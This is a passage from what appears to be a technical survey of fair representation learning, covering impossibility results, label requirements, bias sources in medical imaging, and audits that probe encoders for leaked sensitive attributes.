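where c_Y and c_S are constants that set the relative cost of false positives and false negatives. If S = 1 marks the group with more approvals, the bar rises with a person's probability of belonging to it. Now suppose this rule would approve Anna and reject Ben, but the encoder gives both the same code. A user who has only the codes must treat them alike and will be wrong about one of them. The cost is zero exactly when everyone with the same code would have received the same decision.

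The three researchers also prove that if the probabilities of Y and S change smoothly with x, the cost is at most a constant times the average distance between the original and cleaned records. On Adult and on ProPublica's reoffending data, the cost of mistrust rose with the weight on fairness, while errors on Y rose only slightly.

The added error on unforeseen tasks may be larger than published results suggest. Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning*, observe that many evaluations use only the task that guided the training, which favors encoders that keep only the features relevant to that task.

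Lechner and colleagues show that the fairness guarantee can fail when the population changes. Any classifier that approves some people and rejects others must approve some members of one group and reject some members of the other. In a population made up of only those people, the parity gap is 1. A representation can therefore guarantee demographic parity in every population only if every classifier built on it gives everyone the same decision.

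That population is extreme, but milder changes also cause harm. Suppose that half of each group has Z = 1 in the training data. A bank branch that specialises in large loans attracts different applicants, and 80 per cent of those from group 0 but only 40 per cent of those from group 1 have Z = 1. A rule that approves people with Z = 1 then has a parity gap of 0.40. Lechner and colleagues also give the example of a branch where the ratio between the groups differs from that in the training data. Changing that ratio alone does no harm, because the approval rate within each group depends only on the mix of applicants within that group.

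For equalized odds, a second task is enough to cause trouble, even in a fixed population. Lechner and colleagues prove that if two tasks differ and at least one has unequal base rates, no representation can allow perfect predictions for both and also guarantee equalized odds for both. The formula for the parity gap gives a short proof:

1. If the representation allows perfect predictions for both tasks, a user can treat the labels of task 2 as predictions for task 1. The guarantee requires these predictions to satisfy equalized odds.
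2. The parity gap of these predictions is the base-rate gap of task 2. By the formula, it equals the base-rate gap of task 1 times |TPR − FPR|, which is below 1 unless the two tasks have identical or exactly opposite labels. If the base-rate gap of task 1 is 0.30 and |TPR − FPR| is 0.5, the base-rate gap of task 2 must be 0.15.
3. The same argument with the tasks exchanged shows that the base-rate gap of task 1 cannot exceed that of task 2. But 0.30 is more than 0.15, so the two requirements conflict. They are compatible only if both base-rate gaps are zero.

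Tasks with opposite labels, such as predicting repayment and predicting default, are a harmless exception.

These results are consistent with the guarantees in earlier sections, which assume that the trusted party trains on the population where users will make decisions and, for equalized odds, has their labels. Shen and colleagues assume that the population does not change, so they present their guarantees for unknown tasks as a complement to the impossibility results. When S and Y are related, these guarantees are only approximate.

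Releasing a separate representation for each task avoids the conflict between tasks, but combining the representations can reveal a person's group. Let Z₁ be a coin flip, and let Z₂ be the same as Z₁ for people in group 0 and the opposite for people in group 1. Each is independent of S, but a user who has both can identify everyone's group by checking whether Z₁ and Z₂ match. Lechner and colleagues prove that two feature sets can each be perfectly fair but maximally unfair together. A trusted party that publishes several representations of the same people therefore has to test them together.

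## What each approach assumes about the data

All three families of methods require the trusted party to know people's group membership, S, for at least some of the training records. They differ in what else they need and in the kinds of groups they can handle.

### Which labels each method needs

| Method | Needs S and Y for the same person | Needs S to encode new people | Groups it handles |
|---|---|---|---|
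| Variational Fair Autoencoder | Yes, for each record with a Y | Yes | Several |
| FFVAE | No, the encoder trains without Y | No | Several yes-or-no attributes and their combinations |
| LAFTR, parity loss | No | No | Two |
| LAFTR, equalized-odds loss | Yes | No | Two |
| CFAIR | Yes | No | Two |
| HSIC penalty on the code | No | No | Any number, or a continuous S |
| FairSplit | No | No | Several, including combinations |
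| MMD-B-Fair, parity version | No | No | Two |
| MMD-B-Fair, equalized-odds version | Yes | No | Two |

The Variational Fair Autoencoder is the only method in the table that needs S after training, because its encoder takes both X and S as inputs, while the others compute Z from X alone. A lender using this autoencoder would have to ask every new applicant which group they belong to.

Whether a method needs S and Y for the same person depends more on the fairness criterion than on the family of method. Demographic parity compares the codes of different groups, so measuring it requires knowing only each person's S, while the task loss requires knowing only each person's Y. A health authority could therefore combine a survey that recorded ethnicity with hospital files that recorded diagnoses. Deka and Sutherland make this point about the parity version of MMD-B-Fair, and they compute its classification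 loss only on the people sampled for their Y. The same reasoning applies to LAFTR's parity loss and to FairSplit, in which no loss term uses both S and Y. The two samples must come from the same population, because an encoder that hides ethnicity among survey respondents may not hide it among hospital patients.

The parity version of MMD-B-Fair also works with rough estimates of S, such as those from randomised response, a survey technique for sensitive questions. Suppose each respondent secretly flips a coin, answers truthfully on heads, and on tails lets a second flip decide the answer. Three quarters of the answers are then true, but the surveyor can't tell which. If the groups are of equal size, a quarter of each reported group actually belongs to the other group. The difference between the reported groups' average kernel features is therefore half the true difference, and the squared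 MMD is a quarter of its true value. It is still zero only when the true distance is zero, so the encoder has the same target but a weaker signal.

Deka and Sutherland claim neither advantage for the equalized-odds version, whose comparisons within each value of Y need both labels for every person.

### Missing and wrong labels

Shkabrii and colleagues tested FairSplit with missing or incorrect values of S. On CelebA, with "attractive" as Y and gender as S, they either deleted some of the gender labels or flipped them at random, keeping all other settings the same. People without a gender label contributed only to the classification loss.

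| Gender labels in training | Parity gap (points) | Average precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 18.3 | 80.4 |
| 10 per cent missing | 21.8 | 81.0 |
| 30 per cent missing | 28.0 | 81.4 |
| 50 per cent missing | 36.7 | 83.3 |
| 70 per cent missing | 46.5 | 84.4 |
| 10 per cent wrong | 28.3 | 82.8 |
| 30 per cent wrong | 53.1 | 85.5 |
| ERM, no labels used | 52.8 | 84.5 |

FairSplit becomes less effective gradually as labels go missing, but quickly as labels become wrong. With 30 per cent of labels missing, it still removed about 70 per cent as much as it does with perfect labels, but with 30 per cent wrong it removed nothing.

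The formula for HSIC explains much of the damage. If each yes-or-no label is wrong with probability p, the covariance between any feature of the code and the recorded S is 1 − 2p times its true value. HSIC adds up squared covariances, so it is multiplied by (1 − 2p)². This leaves 64 per cent of the penalty when 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, and 16 per cent when 30 per cent are wrong. A larger penalty weight might therefore have recovered some of the gain, but Shkabrii and colleagues did not retune it.

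Some adversarial methods instead estimate the missing values of S. FairGNN, a method for data about people in networks, trains an extra network to do this, and its adversary then uses the known and estimated values together. According to the survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), this does not suit data with too many missing values. The CelebA results suggest how accurate the estimates must be. FairSplit's parity gap was nearly the same with 30 per cent of labels missing (28.0 points) as with 10 per cent wrong (28.3 points), and an estimator that is right two times out of three would turn the first case into the second. A worse estimator would probably do more harm than leaving the labels blank, although a real estimator's mistakes are not random flips.

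When nobody has recorded S at all, the options are poor. In a study of 12,600 models, Locatello and colleagues found that disentangling without labels is unreliable. The adversarial methods in the survey instead try to make predictions as good as possible for the worst-served group, whoever its members are. Li and colleagues counted 246 papers on a labelled attribute in their review, but only 8 on a known but unlabelled attribute and 30 on an unknown one. The methods in the 8 papers mostly build knowledge of the attribute into the model, while those in the 30 look for training examples that go against the bias and give them more weight.

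### Several groups, continuous attributes and combinations

Many methods handle only two groups. Of the seven earlier fairness methods that Shkabrii and colleagues compared with FairSplit, five, including MMD-B-Fair, cannot handle more by design. Deka and Sutherland consider the extension to a few groups straightforward, but comparing groups in pairs takes 6 comparisons for four groups and 45 for ten, and each comparison has fewer samples as the number of groups grows. An adversary can have one output per group, and HSIC can use one indicator per group, so neither needs pairwise comparisons.

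For a continuous attribute such as age, researchers often divide people into bands, as Madras and colleagues did on Heritage Health with a split at 70. A representation that is independent of the band can still reveal age within it. Suppose half the people under 70 are aged 30 and have z = 0, the other half are aged 60 and have z = 1, and people over 70 get 0 or 1 with equal probability. Then z is independent of being over 70, but a user who approves only people with z = 1 accepts every 60-year-old and rejects every 30-year-old.

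HSIC can compare ages directly, so it doesn't need them grouped into bands. An adversary can also predict age as a number, but if it minimises squared error it can miss dependence that leaves the average age unchanged, as in the sine and cosine example of Sadeghi and colleagues. *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (2025) uses an expectation of integral probability metrics, the class of distances that includes the MMD.

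Fairness for each attribute separately does not guarantee fairness for combinations of attributes. Suppose a population has equal numbers of young women, older women, young men and older men, and a rule approves all the young women and older men but no one else. The rule approves half of each sex and half of each age group, so the parity gap is zero for both sex and age, even though it approves every young woman and no young man.

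The simplest remedy is to treat each combination of sensitive attributes as its own group. Shkabrii and colleagues did this on COMPAS with sex and age, which gave four groups. FairSplit reduced the largest parity gap between any two groups from 35.2 to 16.8 points, while average precision fell from 69.1 to 66.8 per cent.

FFVAE protects a combination of sensitive attributes by deleting the number that encodes each one from the representation. But its disentanglement term can reach zero only if these numbers are independent of one another. That is impossible when each number captures its own attribute and the attributes are correlated, as they were in the Communities and Crime data.

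### What small groups do

Combining attributes quickly produces tiny groups. Young women make up 5 per cent of the 5,278 people in the COMPAS data, or about 264 people. Deka and Sutherland trained with batches of 64, and a random batch of that size would contain 3.2 young women on average. About one batch in six would have fewer than two, and the unbiased estimate of the MMD needs at least two to measure similarity within the group. Drawing a fixed number of people from each group solves this, but the same few people then appear repeatedly, and the encoder may learn to hide the attributes of only those people.

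A penalty for equalized odds divides the data further, by Y as well as S. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) used fair normalizing flows to make representations independent of S within each value of Y on five tabular datasets. This method is outside the three families and uses invertible networks, whose output distributions can be calculated exactly. The equalized-odds gap shrank on four datasets. On Communities and Crime, where one combination of S and Y had fewer than 80 records, the gap grew from 0.20 to 0.28.

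The smaller group also counts for less in the HSIC kernel penalty, as the earlier calculation showed. Adversaries with an ordinary log loss have a similar weakness. An adversary that knows only the group sizes has a loss of 0.693 when the groups are equal and 0.199 when one group makes up 5 per cent of the data. The loss cannot fall below zero, so an encoder whose code reveals everyone's group has less than a third as much to gain by hiding S in the unequal case.

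Shkabrii and colleagues found that the adversarial method of Zhang and colleagues narrowed the parity gap less when one gender was rare in the CelebA training data. With the original mix of 58 and 42 per cent, the method narrowed the gap by about 7 points. When the data were resampled so that one gender made up only 5 per cent, the gap was 52.3 points, against 54.0 for ERM. LAFTR and CFAIR give each group equal weight in the adversary's loss, which should help, but Shkabrii and colleagues did not include them.

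### Three sources of bias

Even with perfect labels and large groups, a method can fail by removing the wrong information. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) analyses when removing S makes predictions better or worse. It uses a causal model, a description of which variables influence others.

In their model, a patient has a true condition D, such as a disease, which nobody observes directly. The recorded label Y is a possibly faulty report of D. The record X has two parts, the features X_D that the condition causes and the features X_S that the sensitive attribute causes. In a photograph of a skin lesion, X_D might be the pixels of the lesion and X_S the colour of the surrounding skin. A dataset is unbiased if X_S does not help to predict Y once X_D is known:

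P(Y | X_D, X_S) = P(Y | X_D).

This can fail in three basic ways. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) gives a medical example of each.

| Source of bias | What differs between groups | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | How the condition looks in the record | Hospitals in one area refer patients for ultrasound later, so the scans show more advanced disease |
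| Prevalence | How common the condition is | Unequal access to healthcare makes a disease more common in one racial group |
| Annotation | How people or programs turn the condition into a label | A language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and makes more mistakes in some languages |

The simplest reason an accurate model would use the patient's group, S, is that a disease can be more common in one group than another. Suppose a shadow appears on the scans of 75 per cent of ill patients and 25 per cent of healthy ones, whatever their group. If 30 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of the other are ill, a patient with a shadow has a 56 per cent chance of being ill in the first group and a 25 per cent chance in the second. A model trained for accuracy will therefore use other features of the scan that indicate the patient's group.

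Whether it should do so is a judgement for someone who knows the field, not a statistical question. If the disease is more common in one group for biological reasons, the difference is useful to a doctor, but if the difference reflects who could afford a diagnosis, the model repeats an injustice. Jones and Glocker stress that the same data can fit opposite causal explanations, so every method for removing bias relies on a judgement about which influences are fair. Jones and colleagues assume that all three differences are unwanted.

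### Why removing S has a cost when nothing changes

Jones and colleagues define two properties a fair representation should have. It is **effective** if it contains no information about S, but ordinary training on the same data would have produced a representation that does. It is **harmless** if, on the test data, it contains as much information about Y as the full record does (I(Y;Z) = I(Y;X)). They prove that no representation has both properties when the training and test data come from the same distribution. Their proof assumes that ordinary training keeps the features that help predict Y and ignores the rest.

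1. X_S depends on S, so a representation that is independent of S can use only X_D.
2. If the representation is effective, ordinary training must have used X_S. By the assumption, it does so only if X_S helps to predict Y when X_D is known, which means that the training data are biased.
3. By the rules of mutual information, I(Y;X) = I(Y;X_D) + I(Y;X_S | X_D). A representation that uses only X_D contains at most I(Y;X_D). If it is harmless, the last term must therefore be zero, which means that the test data are unbiased.
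4. Biased training data and unbiased test data cannot have the same distribution.

Step 1 does not always hold. Suppose a blood marker is 0 for healthy and 1 for ill people in one group, and 1 for healthy and 2 for ill people in the other. Half of each group is ill, and each record includes the person's group. Subtracting 1 from the marker in the second group gives a code that is 0 for healthy people and 1 for ill people in both groups. This code uses X_S, is independent of S and predicts the disease perfectly.

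The conclusion still holds, because a shorter argument avoids this step. Let p(x) be the probability that Y = 1 for a person with record x. If ordinary training keeps only what helps to predict Y, its representation is a function of p(x). If Z is harmless and the distribution is the same, p(x) can be calculated from Z, so the ordinary representation is also a function of Z. Since Z is independent of S, the ordinary representation is too. Ordinary training would therefore have hidden S anyway, so Z is not effective. The same argument works for equalized odds if "independent of S" is replaced with "independent of S within each value of Y".

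Zhao and Gordon's base-rate bound quantifies the loss in accuracy when prevalence differs between groups. The proposition does not quantify the loss, but it also covers differences in presentation and annotation. Jones and colleagues use the proposition to explain why earlier comparisons on randomly split data found that fair representation learning had no consistent advantage over ERM.

The weak point is the assumption that ordinary training stores little irrelevant information about S. Jones and colleagues accept that a network with too little data may pick up such information, and that a fairness penalty could then help it learn, but they doubt that this matters much for large modern networks. Parikh and colleagues, however, found that networks that detect edema, a build-up of fluid, on chest X-rays stored far more information about sex than they needed. A probe could tell men from women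 with an AUC of 0.98. (The AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, and 0.5 is chance.) Making the representation nearly independent of sex within each value of Y reduced this to 0.60, while the AUC for edema fell only from 0.84 to 0.83.

### Training on biased data and testing on unbiased data

The proposition leaves open the case in which the bias disappears after training. Jones and colleagues studied it with five collections of medical images. Pairing each collection with the attributes it records gave 11 combinations, and the task in each was to tell ill from healthy patients. The combinations differ greatly in how easily a network can read S from an image. Jones and Glocker report these AUCs for networks that predict the group:

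| Collection | Sex | Age over 60 | Race or skin type |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA (photographs of the retina) | 0.64 | 0.81 | |
| HAM10000 (skin) | 0.72 | 0.80 | |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin) | | | 0.89 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| MIMIC (chest X-rays) | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Jones and colleagues treated the original images as unbiased and made three biased versions of each training set by altering the data for half of the ill patients in one group. For presentation bias they blurred these patients' images, for prevalence bias they removed the patients, and for annotation bias they relabelled them as healthy. They trained an ordinary network, an adversarial method and CFAIR on the original and the three biased versions. Repeating this for 11 combinations and five random seeds made 660 training runs. They did not alter the test images.

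When the training images were also unaltered, the adversarial method was never noticeably more accurate than the ordinary network for either group, as the proposition predicts. It lost the most accuracy where S was hard to infer from the images. Jones and colleagues suggest that in such images the features that reveal S are more entangled with those that reveal the disease.

When the training images were biased, the adversarial method helped most under presentation bias, where it raised accuracy for the disadvantaged group if S was easy to read. It helped little under prevalence and annotation bias. Under all three types of bias, its advantage over ERM grew with the readability of S, and it made predictions substantially worse for both groups when S was hard to read. CFAIR showed the same pattern.

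The effect of readability has a simple explanation. A network's best prediction for an image x is

P(Y | x) = Σₛ P(Y | x, S = s) · P(S = s | x).

Suppose two groups of equal size have images that clearly show the disease, but the records wrongly list 60 per cent of the ill patients in group 1 as healthy. If the network can infer the group from the image, it gives ill patients in group 1 a probability of 0.4 and classifies them as healthy. If it cannot, it gives all ill patients the average of 1 and 0.4, which is 0.7, and correctly classifies them as ill. Hiding S is therefore useful only if the image reveals it; otherwise, an adversary can only damage other features. In a corresponding experiment with ordinary networks, Jones and Glocker mislabelled a quarter of the ill patients in one group. Accuracy fell significantly only in combinations where the AUC for predicting S was above 0.9.

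Presentation bias probably suited the adversary because of how the experiment created it. Only ill patients in one group had blurred images, so blur was a sign of both illness and group membership. An adversary that penalises the encoder for revealing the group therefore also discourages it from using blur. Deleting or relabelling patients adds no such mark to the images.

Parikh and colleagues offer a reason for the weak results under prevalence bias. Z and S can stop being independent when the population changes, as in the bank branch example, even if only the proportion of people who are ill changes. In the lending example, rule B approves 48 per cent of both groups. If half of group 1 would repay instead of 30 per cent, the same rule approves 60 per cent of group 1, and the parity gap becomes 0.12. Independence within each value of Y still holds after this change, because it doesn't depend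 on how many people have each value. Rule A's error rates would therefore stay equal, though its parity gap would change too. Parikh and colleagues also trained on data with equal base rates and tested on data with increasingly unequal ones. The parity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19 with full independence, while the equalized-odds gap went from 0.05 to 0.03 with independence within each value of Y.

By this reasoning, CFAIR should have done better than the plain adversary under prevalence bias, and it is unclear why it didn't. Jones and colleagues gave CFAIR's adversaries a weight of only 0.05, which may have been too weak, compared with 1.0 for the plain method. Under annotation bias, conditioning on Y should not be expected to help, because Y itself is biased.

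The link with readability is also hard to interpret, because all six combinations with an AUC above 0.9 come from the two collections of chest X-rays, so readability, image type and data source vary together. Jones and colleagues also used one adversary weight for every combination, which may have been too high where there was little to remove. Their "unbiased" test images are ordinary hospital data, and they acknowledge that real datasets usually contain some bias of their own.

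### What this means for disentangling and kernel methods

The proposition also covers disentangling and kernel methods, because it concerns independence regardless of how an encoder achieves it. The experiments do not test those two families. Jones and colleagues chose adversarial methods as representative because an earlier benchmark on medical images had found no significant differences between fair representation methods. But that benchmark used training and test data from the same distribution, so it cannot show how the families compare when the bias disappears.

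Some separate evidence for kernel methods comes from Deka and Sutherland's version of Adult, in which sex and income were strongly related in the training data but unrelated in the test data. This resembles a prevalence bias that disappears at test time. The equalized-odds version of MMD-B-Fair combined accuracy and fairness better than four competitors, including LAFTR and CFAIR. Because this is one tabular dataset, with sex given as a column or easily inferred from others, the result is weak evidence about images in which S is hard to read.

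The blurred images would be a hard test for disentangling methods, because the decoder has to rebuild the blur and so the code must store it. If FFVAE worked as intended, it would store the blur with S and delete both. But blur is also associated with illness in the training data, so a method like CAD-VAE, which reserves part of the code for information that S and Y share, might store the blur there and pass it to the classifier.

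Methods of any family that aim for equalized odds also assume that the condition looks much the same in both groups. Suppose 80 per cent of the ill patients in one group have mild disease and 80 per cent in the other have severe disease. A code that recorded severity would reveal S among the ill, so the penalty pushes the encoder to blur the difference. Parikh and colleagues warn that the same code may then stand for a mild case in one group and a severe case in the other. A doctor deciding whom to treat first would lose the most important information.

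These approaches are hard to test outside a simulation because this requires biased data for training and unbiased data for testing. Jones and colleagues point out that anyone who had the unbiased data could train on them instead.

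## How much sensitive information remains

After training an encoder, a trusted party still has to decide whether the codes are safe to release. The usual evidence is that a probe predicts the sensitive attribute S no better than chance. Cerrato and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that this evidence can mislead, because an ordinary neural network may not remove any information about S.

### Why a one-to-one network removes nothing

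Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant and applies an activation function to every resulting number. Common activation functions such as the sigmoid and tanh are one-to-one, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. Cerrato and colleagues prove that if a deterministic network maps records to codes one-to-one, then I(Z;S) = I(X;S) at every layer. The proof takes four steps:

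1. Each code comes from exactly one record, so the codes and the records have the same entropy, H(Z) = H(X).
2. Each pair (Z, S) likewise corresponds to exactly one pair (X, S), so H(Z, S) = H(X, S).
3. By the chain rule of entropy, H(Z|S) = H(Z, S) − H(S) = H(X, S) − H(S) = H(X|S).
4. Therefore I(Z;S) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) = H(X) − H(X|S) = I(X;S).

A one-to-one encoder leaves the total variation distance between the groups unchanged, because every region of records corresponds to a region of codes. If the original records reveal everyone's sex, some classifier on Z has a parity gap of 1, whatever penalty the encoder was trained with.

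The theorem's conditions cover only the activation function, but the weights must also map different records to different values. Cerrato and colleagues say that different records get different codes even when the code has fewer dimensions than the record. For discrete records this is almost always true. If a record has two yes-or-no columns, the code z = tanh(x₁ + 0.01x₂) takes four different values. Only a few exact weights on x₂, such as 0, would merge any of them, and gradient descent practically never lands on one.

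When records are continuous, a layer that reduces the number of dimensions has to merge some records, and it can remove S in the process. In Zhou and colleagues' linear example, the code x₂ is deterministic and independent of S. The theorem is therefore a serious concern for census-style data with many categorical columns, but it does not prove that deterministic encoders always fail.

### Ways around the theorem

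**Random codes** fall outside the theorem because the same record can produce many codes. Suppose an encoder gives everyone in group 0 the code −0.1 and everyone in group 1 the code +0.1. The sign reveals the group. If the encoder adds standard normal noise, the best possible guess of the group is right only 54 per cent of the time. The trusted party must release the noisy code, not its mean. Releasing the mean made the Flexibly Fair VAE's predictions much less fair. The trusted party should also release only one draw per person, because averaging 1,000 draws would cancel most of the noise and make the best guess right 99.9 per cent of the time.

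Coarse rounding merges codes permanently. If one group's code is −0.1 and the other's is +0.1, rounding to the nearest whole number gives 0 for both. Ordinary computer arithmetic also rounds, so real networks are never exactly one-to-one. With 32-bit numbers, for example, the sigmoid function returns exactly 1 for any input above about 17.

**ReLU**, the activation function max(0, x), turns every negative number into 0, so it can merge records too. But with discrete records, I(Z;S) changes only when two codes merge or separate. Otherwise its gradient is zero, which gives the optimiser no direction. Practical methods replace I(Z;S) with a smooth penalty, which can pull codes closer together without ever merging them.

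Information can also be present but hard to extract. Encrypting every record with one fixed secret key is one-to-one, so the encrypted records contain as much information about S as the originals, but no realistic probe could extract it. Cerrato and colleagues similarly note that as an encoder's codes for different groups move closer together, they may become harder for a classifier to tell apart. The theorem therefore doesn't determine how much a user would learn from a given representation, which has to be tested by experiment.

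### An audit of eight methods

Cerrato and colleagues tested eight methods on six datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, Portuguese bank marketing records with age as S, and recent census data from Alaska and from Hawaii with race as S. They chose these two states because non-linear models predicted race much better than linear ones, which should make race information hard to remove.

For each method and dataset, the audit went as follows:

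1. Split the data at random into training and test sets, 15 times.
2. For each split, try 100 settings of the method's hyperparameters with threefold cross-validation, and keep the setting that predicts Y best without a fairness penalty.
3. Retrain the model with that setting at 11 fairness weights γ, from 0 to 1.
4. Take the output of the second-to-last layer as the representation.
5. Run AutoML, software that automatically tries many kinds of classifier and settings, to find the best probe for S, and test that probe on the held-out people.

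This required about 225,000 model fits and 110,000 AutoML fits, about 14 AutoML fits per representation. Earlier papers typically trained only a few probes and did not always report their settings.

| Method | How it tries to hide S | Type of code |
|---|---|---|
| BinaryMI | Penalty on mutual information, calculated for units that are randomly on or off | Random |
| DetBinaryMI | The same penalty without the randomness | Rounded |
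| Variational Fair Autoencoder | Decoder that receives S, plus an MMD penalty | Random |
| ICVAE, the method of Moyer and colleagues | Upper bound on I(Z;S) | Random |
| DebiasClassifier | Adversary with gradient reversal | Deterministic |
| Deep Domain Confusion | MMD penalty | Deterministic |
| Prototypes of Zemel and colleagues | Equal average probabilities in each group | Deterministic |
| NVP | Invertible network that moves S into one dimension, which is then set to zero | Deterministic |

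The prototype method was random in its original description, but the software used in the audit returned the same continuous numbers every time.

As γ rose, the best probe approached chance for the four methods with random or rounded codes, but it stayed well above chance at many or all values of γ for the four deterministic methods. NVP leaked sensitive information on every dataset. On COMPAS, the adversarial method had the best trade-off between accuracy and fair decisions, yet its representation still revealed race.

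Comparing the Variational Fair Autoencoder with Deep Domain Confusion is especially useful for judging the effect of noise, because both use an MMD penalty but only the first adds noise. DetBinaryMI's success suggests that rounding can reduce sensitive information without randomness. Replacing tanh with ReLU in the adversarial method did not consistently help, and the probe's performance hardly changed with γ.

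The noise in random codes hides information about Y as well as S. The deterministic methods generally predicted Y more accurately and varied less between runs. The audit may also have put some methods at a disadvantage, because their hyperparameters were chosen for accuracy at γ = 0 and not for hiding S. An adversarial method tuned to hide S might have left less information about it.

Models that leaked S still made fair decisions. Cerrato and colleagues suggest this is because, when S and Y are correlated, a classifier that predicts Y poorly also tends to treat the groups similarly. A small parity gap can therefore come from a weak final layer on a representation that still contains S. A better classifier trained on the same representation could have a much larger gap.

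*Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) reports exact figures from a smaller audit of three adversarial training methods on Adult. The audit attacked each method first with networks like those used in training, then with stronger attacks. Random guessing would be 50 per cent accurate.

| Method | Accuracy on Y (%) | Sex predicted by a network like the training adversary (%) | Sex predicted by a stronger attack (%) |
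|---|---|---|---|
| LAFTR | 86.1 | 72.1 | 84.6 |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 85.9 | 50.0 | 85.2 |
| Adversarial Forgetting | 86.0 | 66.7 | 74.5 |

For LAFTR, the stronger attack just used a larger network, with three layers of 200 units instead of one layer of eight. For the other two methods, it applied simple preprocessing to the codes before training the network. MaxEnt-ARL had seemed to hide sex perfectly but turned out to be the worst of the three at hiding it. Elazar and Goldberg had already found the same kind of leak in text.

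### Probes compared with two-sample tests

Deka and Sutherland audited representations with probes and a statistical test. They first trained neural-network probes on codes from several methods at a range of fairness weights. A probe that learns nothing will predict the larger group for everyone, which is correct for 50 per cent of their Adult test set, 66 per cent of COMPAS and 76 per cent of Heritage Health.

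Probe accuracy fell to these rates on codes from both versions of MMD-B-Fair and from sIPM, although sIPM needed a slightly higher fairness weight. The probes reached 100 per cent accuracy, even when the fairness weight was high, on codes from LAFTR and from FCRL, a 2021 method by Umang Gupta and colleagues that penalises an estimate of mutual information.

LAFTR's results vary widely between audits. Madras and colleagues' probe barely beat guessing, while Balunović and colleagues' stronger attack reached 85 per cent and Deka and Sutherland's probes reached 100. The audits used different probes, network sizes and training settings, so we can't attribute the spread to a single cause.

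A representation can also leak a lot of sensitive information when a probe's accuracy is no higher than the majority rate. In the single-bit example from the section on adversarial training, the most accurate probe predicts the larger group for everyone, yet a classifier that approves people with z = 1 has a parity gap of 0.368. A two-sample test that compares how often z = 1 occurs among 64 people from each group would almost always detect this difference.

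The auditor can avoid part of this problem by reporting **balanced accuracy**, the average of the probe's accuracies on the two groups, which gives both groups equal weight. In the example, a probe that guesses the smaller group whenever z = 1 has a balanced accuracy of (0.968 + 0.400)/2 = 0.684.

Two-sample tests with a learned kernel are also more general than probes. Any yes-or-no classifier h defines a kernel k(a, b) = h(a)h(b), and the MMD with this kernel is the difference between the groups' average values of h, which is the classifier's parity gap. Each probe is therefore equivalent to a particular kernel, and learning the kernel can recover that one or find a better one.

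Deka and Sutherland applied such a test to their own representations. They trained a small network with a Gaussian kernel on top to make the test for S as powerful as possible, then measured how often it rejected the null hypothesis on 64 samples at a time. It detected differences in codes from which probes had predicted S no better than the majority rate. They did not run it on codes from sIPM, so it is unknown whether that method would have done better.

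A kernel test that rejects equality is evidence that the groups' codes differ, but not that the difference is large enough to matter. A probe with balanced accuracy b is a classifier with a parity gap of 2b − 1, so a user of the codes could cause a gap at least that large. Neither audit sets an upper limit on the remaining sensitive information, since a better probe or kernel may exist.

### What non-linear probes found in FairSplit

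Shkabrii and colleagues probed FairSplit and its competitors with a logistic regression and a neural network that has two hidden layers of 256 units. The probes received only the Fair Space from FairSplit, but the whole representation that each competitor's classifier used. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Adult, linear | Adult, non-linear | UTKFace, linear | UTKFace, non-linear | COMPAS, linear | COMPAS, non-linear |
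|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 | 33 | 33 | 25 | 25 |
| ERM | 71.7 | 79.1 | 69.4 | 68.2 | 45.1 | 48.5 |
| Adversary on the output (Zhang and colleagues) | 80.0 | 80.1 | 70.0 | 66.4 | 48.7 | 47.8 |
| HSIC on the predictions | 72.0 | 78.6 | 64.8 | 62.2 | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| MMD-B-Fair | 68.9 | 79.3 | | | | |
| FairSplit | 60.5 | 78.5 | 48.9 | 60.6 | 25.3 | 35.2 |

FairSplit hid S best from linear probes on all three datasets, and on COMPAS the linear probe did no better than guessing. The non-linear probe beat the linear one on every dataset. On Adult it scored 78.5 per cent, almost the same as on ERM's representation, although FairSplit had nearly closed the parity gap in income predictions. By the formula above, a user who wanted to discriminate could build a classifier on FairSplit's representation with a parity gap of about 57 points.

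MMD-B-Fair also did much worse here than in Deka and Sutherland's own audit, probably because of the fairness weight. Shkabrii and colleagues considered only settings that kept most of ERM's average precision, which led to a weight of 0.5 on Adult, while Deka and Sutherland tried weights of up to 10,000. A method can hide S at one setting and leak it at another, so auditors have to test the exact encoder that the trusted party will release.

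The results on face photographs are similar. With a frozen CLIP model and four targets, a linear probe predicted gender from the Fair Space with 50 to 64 per cent balanced accuracy, but the non-linear probe reached 89 to 97 per cent. In the smaller image network trained to predict attractiveness, even the linear probe scored 88.2 per cent on the Fair Space, compared with 85.7 per cent on the ERM model's whole representation. Yet FairSplit's parity gap on that task was about a third of ERM's.

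This does not contradict the theorem behind FairSplit, which limits the gap in average scores for a linear classifier whose weights are no larger than B. Suppose the groups' codes are centred on 0 and 0.01, each with a spread of 0.002. A classifier with a weight of 1 gives the groups nearly the same scores, but a probe or a later user's classifier can use a weight of 1,000 and separate them almost perfectly.

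### Certificates from invertible encoders

A certificate is an upper limit on the parity gap of every possible classifier trained on the representation. The natural way to obtain one is to find the best possible adversary, which guesses, for each code z, the group in which z is more likely. Its balanced accuracy is (1 + Δ)/2, where Δ is the total variation distance between the groups' code distributions, and Δ is also the largest possible parity gap. Finding this adversary requires knowing how likely each code is in each group, which nobody can calculate for an ordinary neural encoder.

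Balunović and colleagues solve this with normalizing flows, the invertible networks that Parikh and colleagues also used. Their method, Fair Normalizing Flows (FNF), trains one flow for each group. If p₀ and p₁ are the distributions of the two groups' records, the likelihood of a code z in group s follows from the change-of-variables formula,

log p(z | s) = log pₛ(fₛ⁻¹(z)) + log |det ∂fₛ⁻¹(z)/∂z|.

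The first term is the likelihood of the record that produced z, and the second corrects for how much the flow stretches or squeezes space at that point. Anyone who knows p₀ and p₁ can then work out the best adversary's guess for any code.

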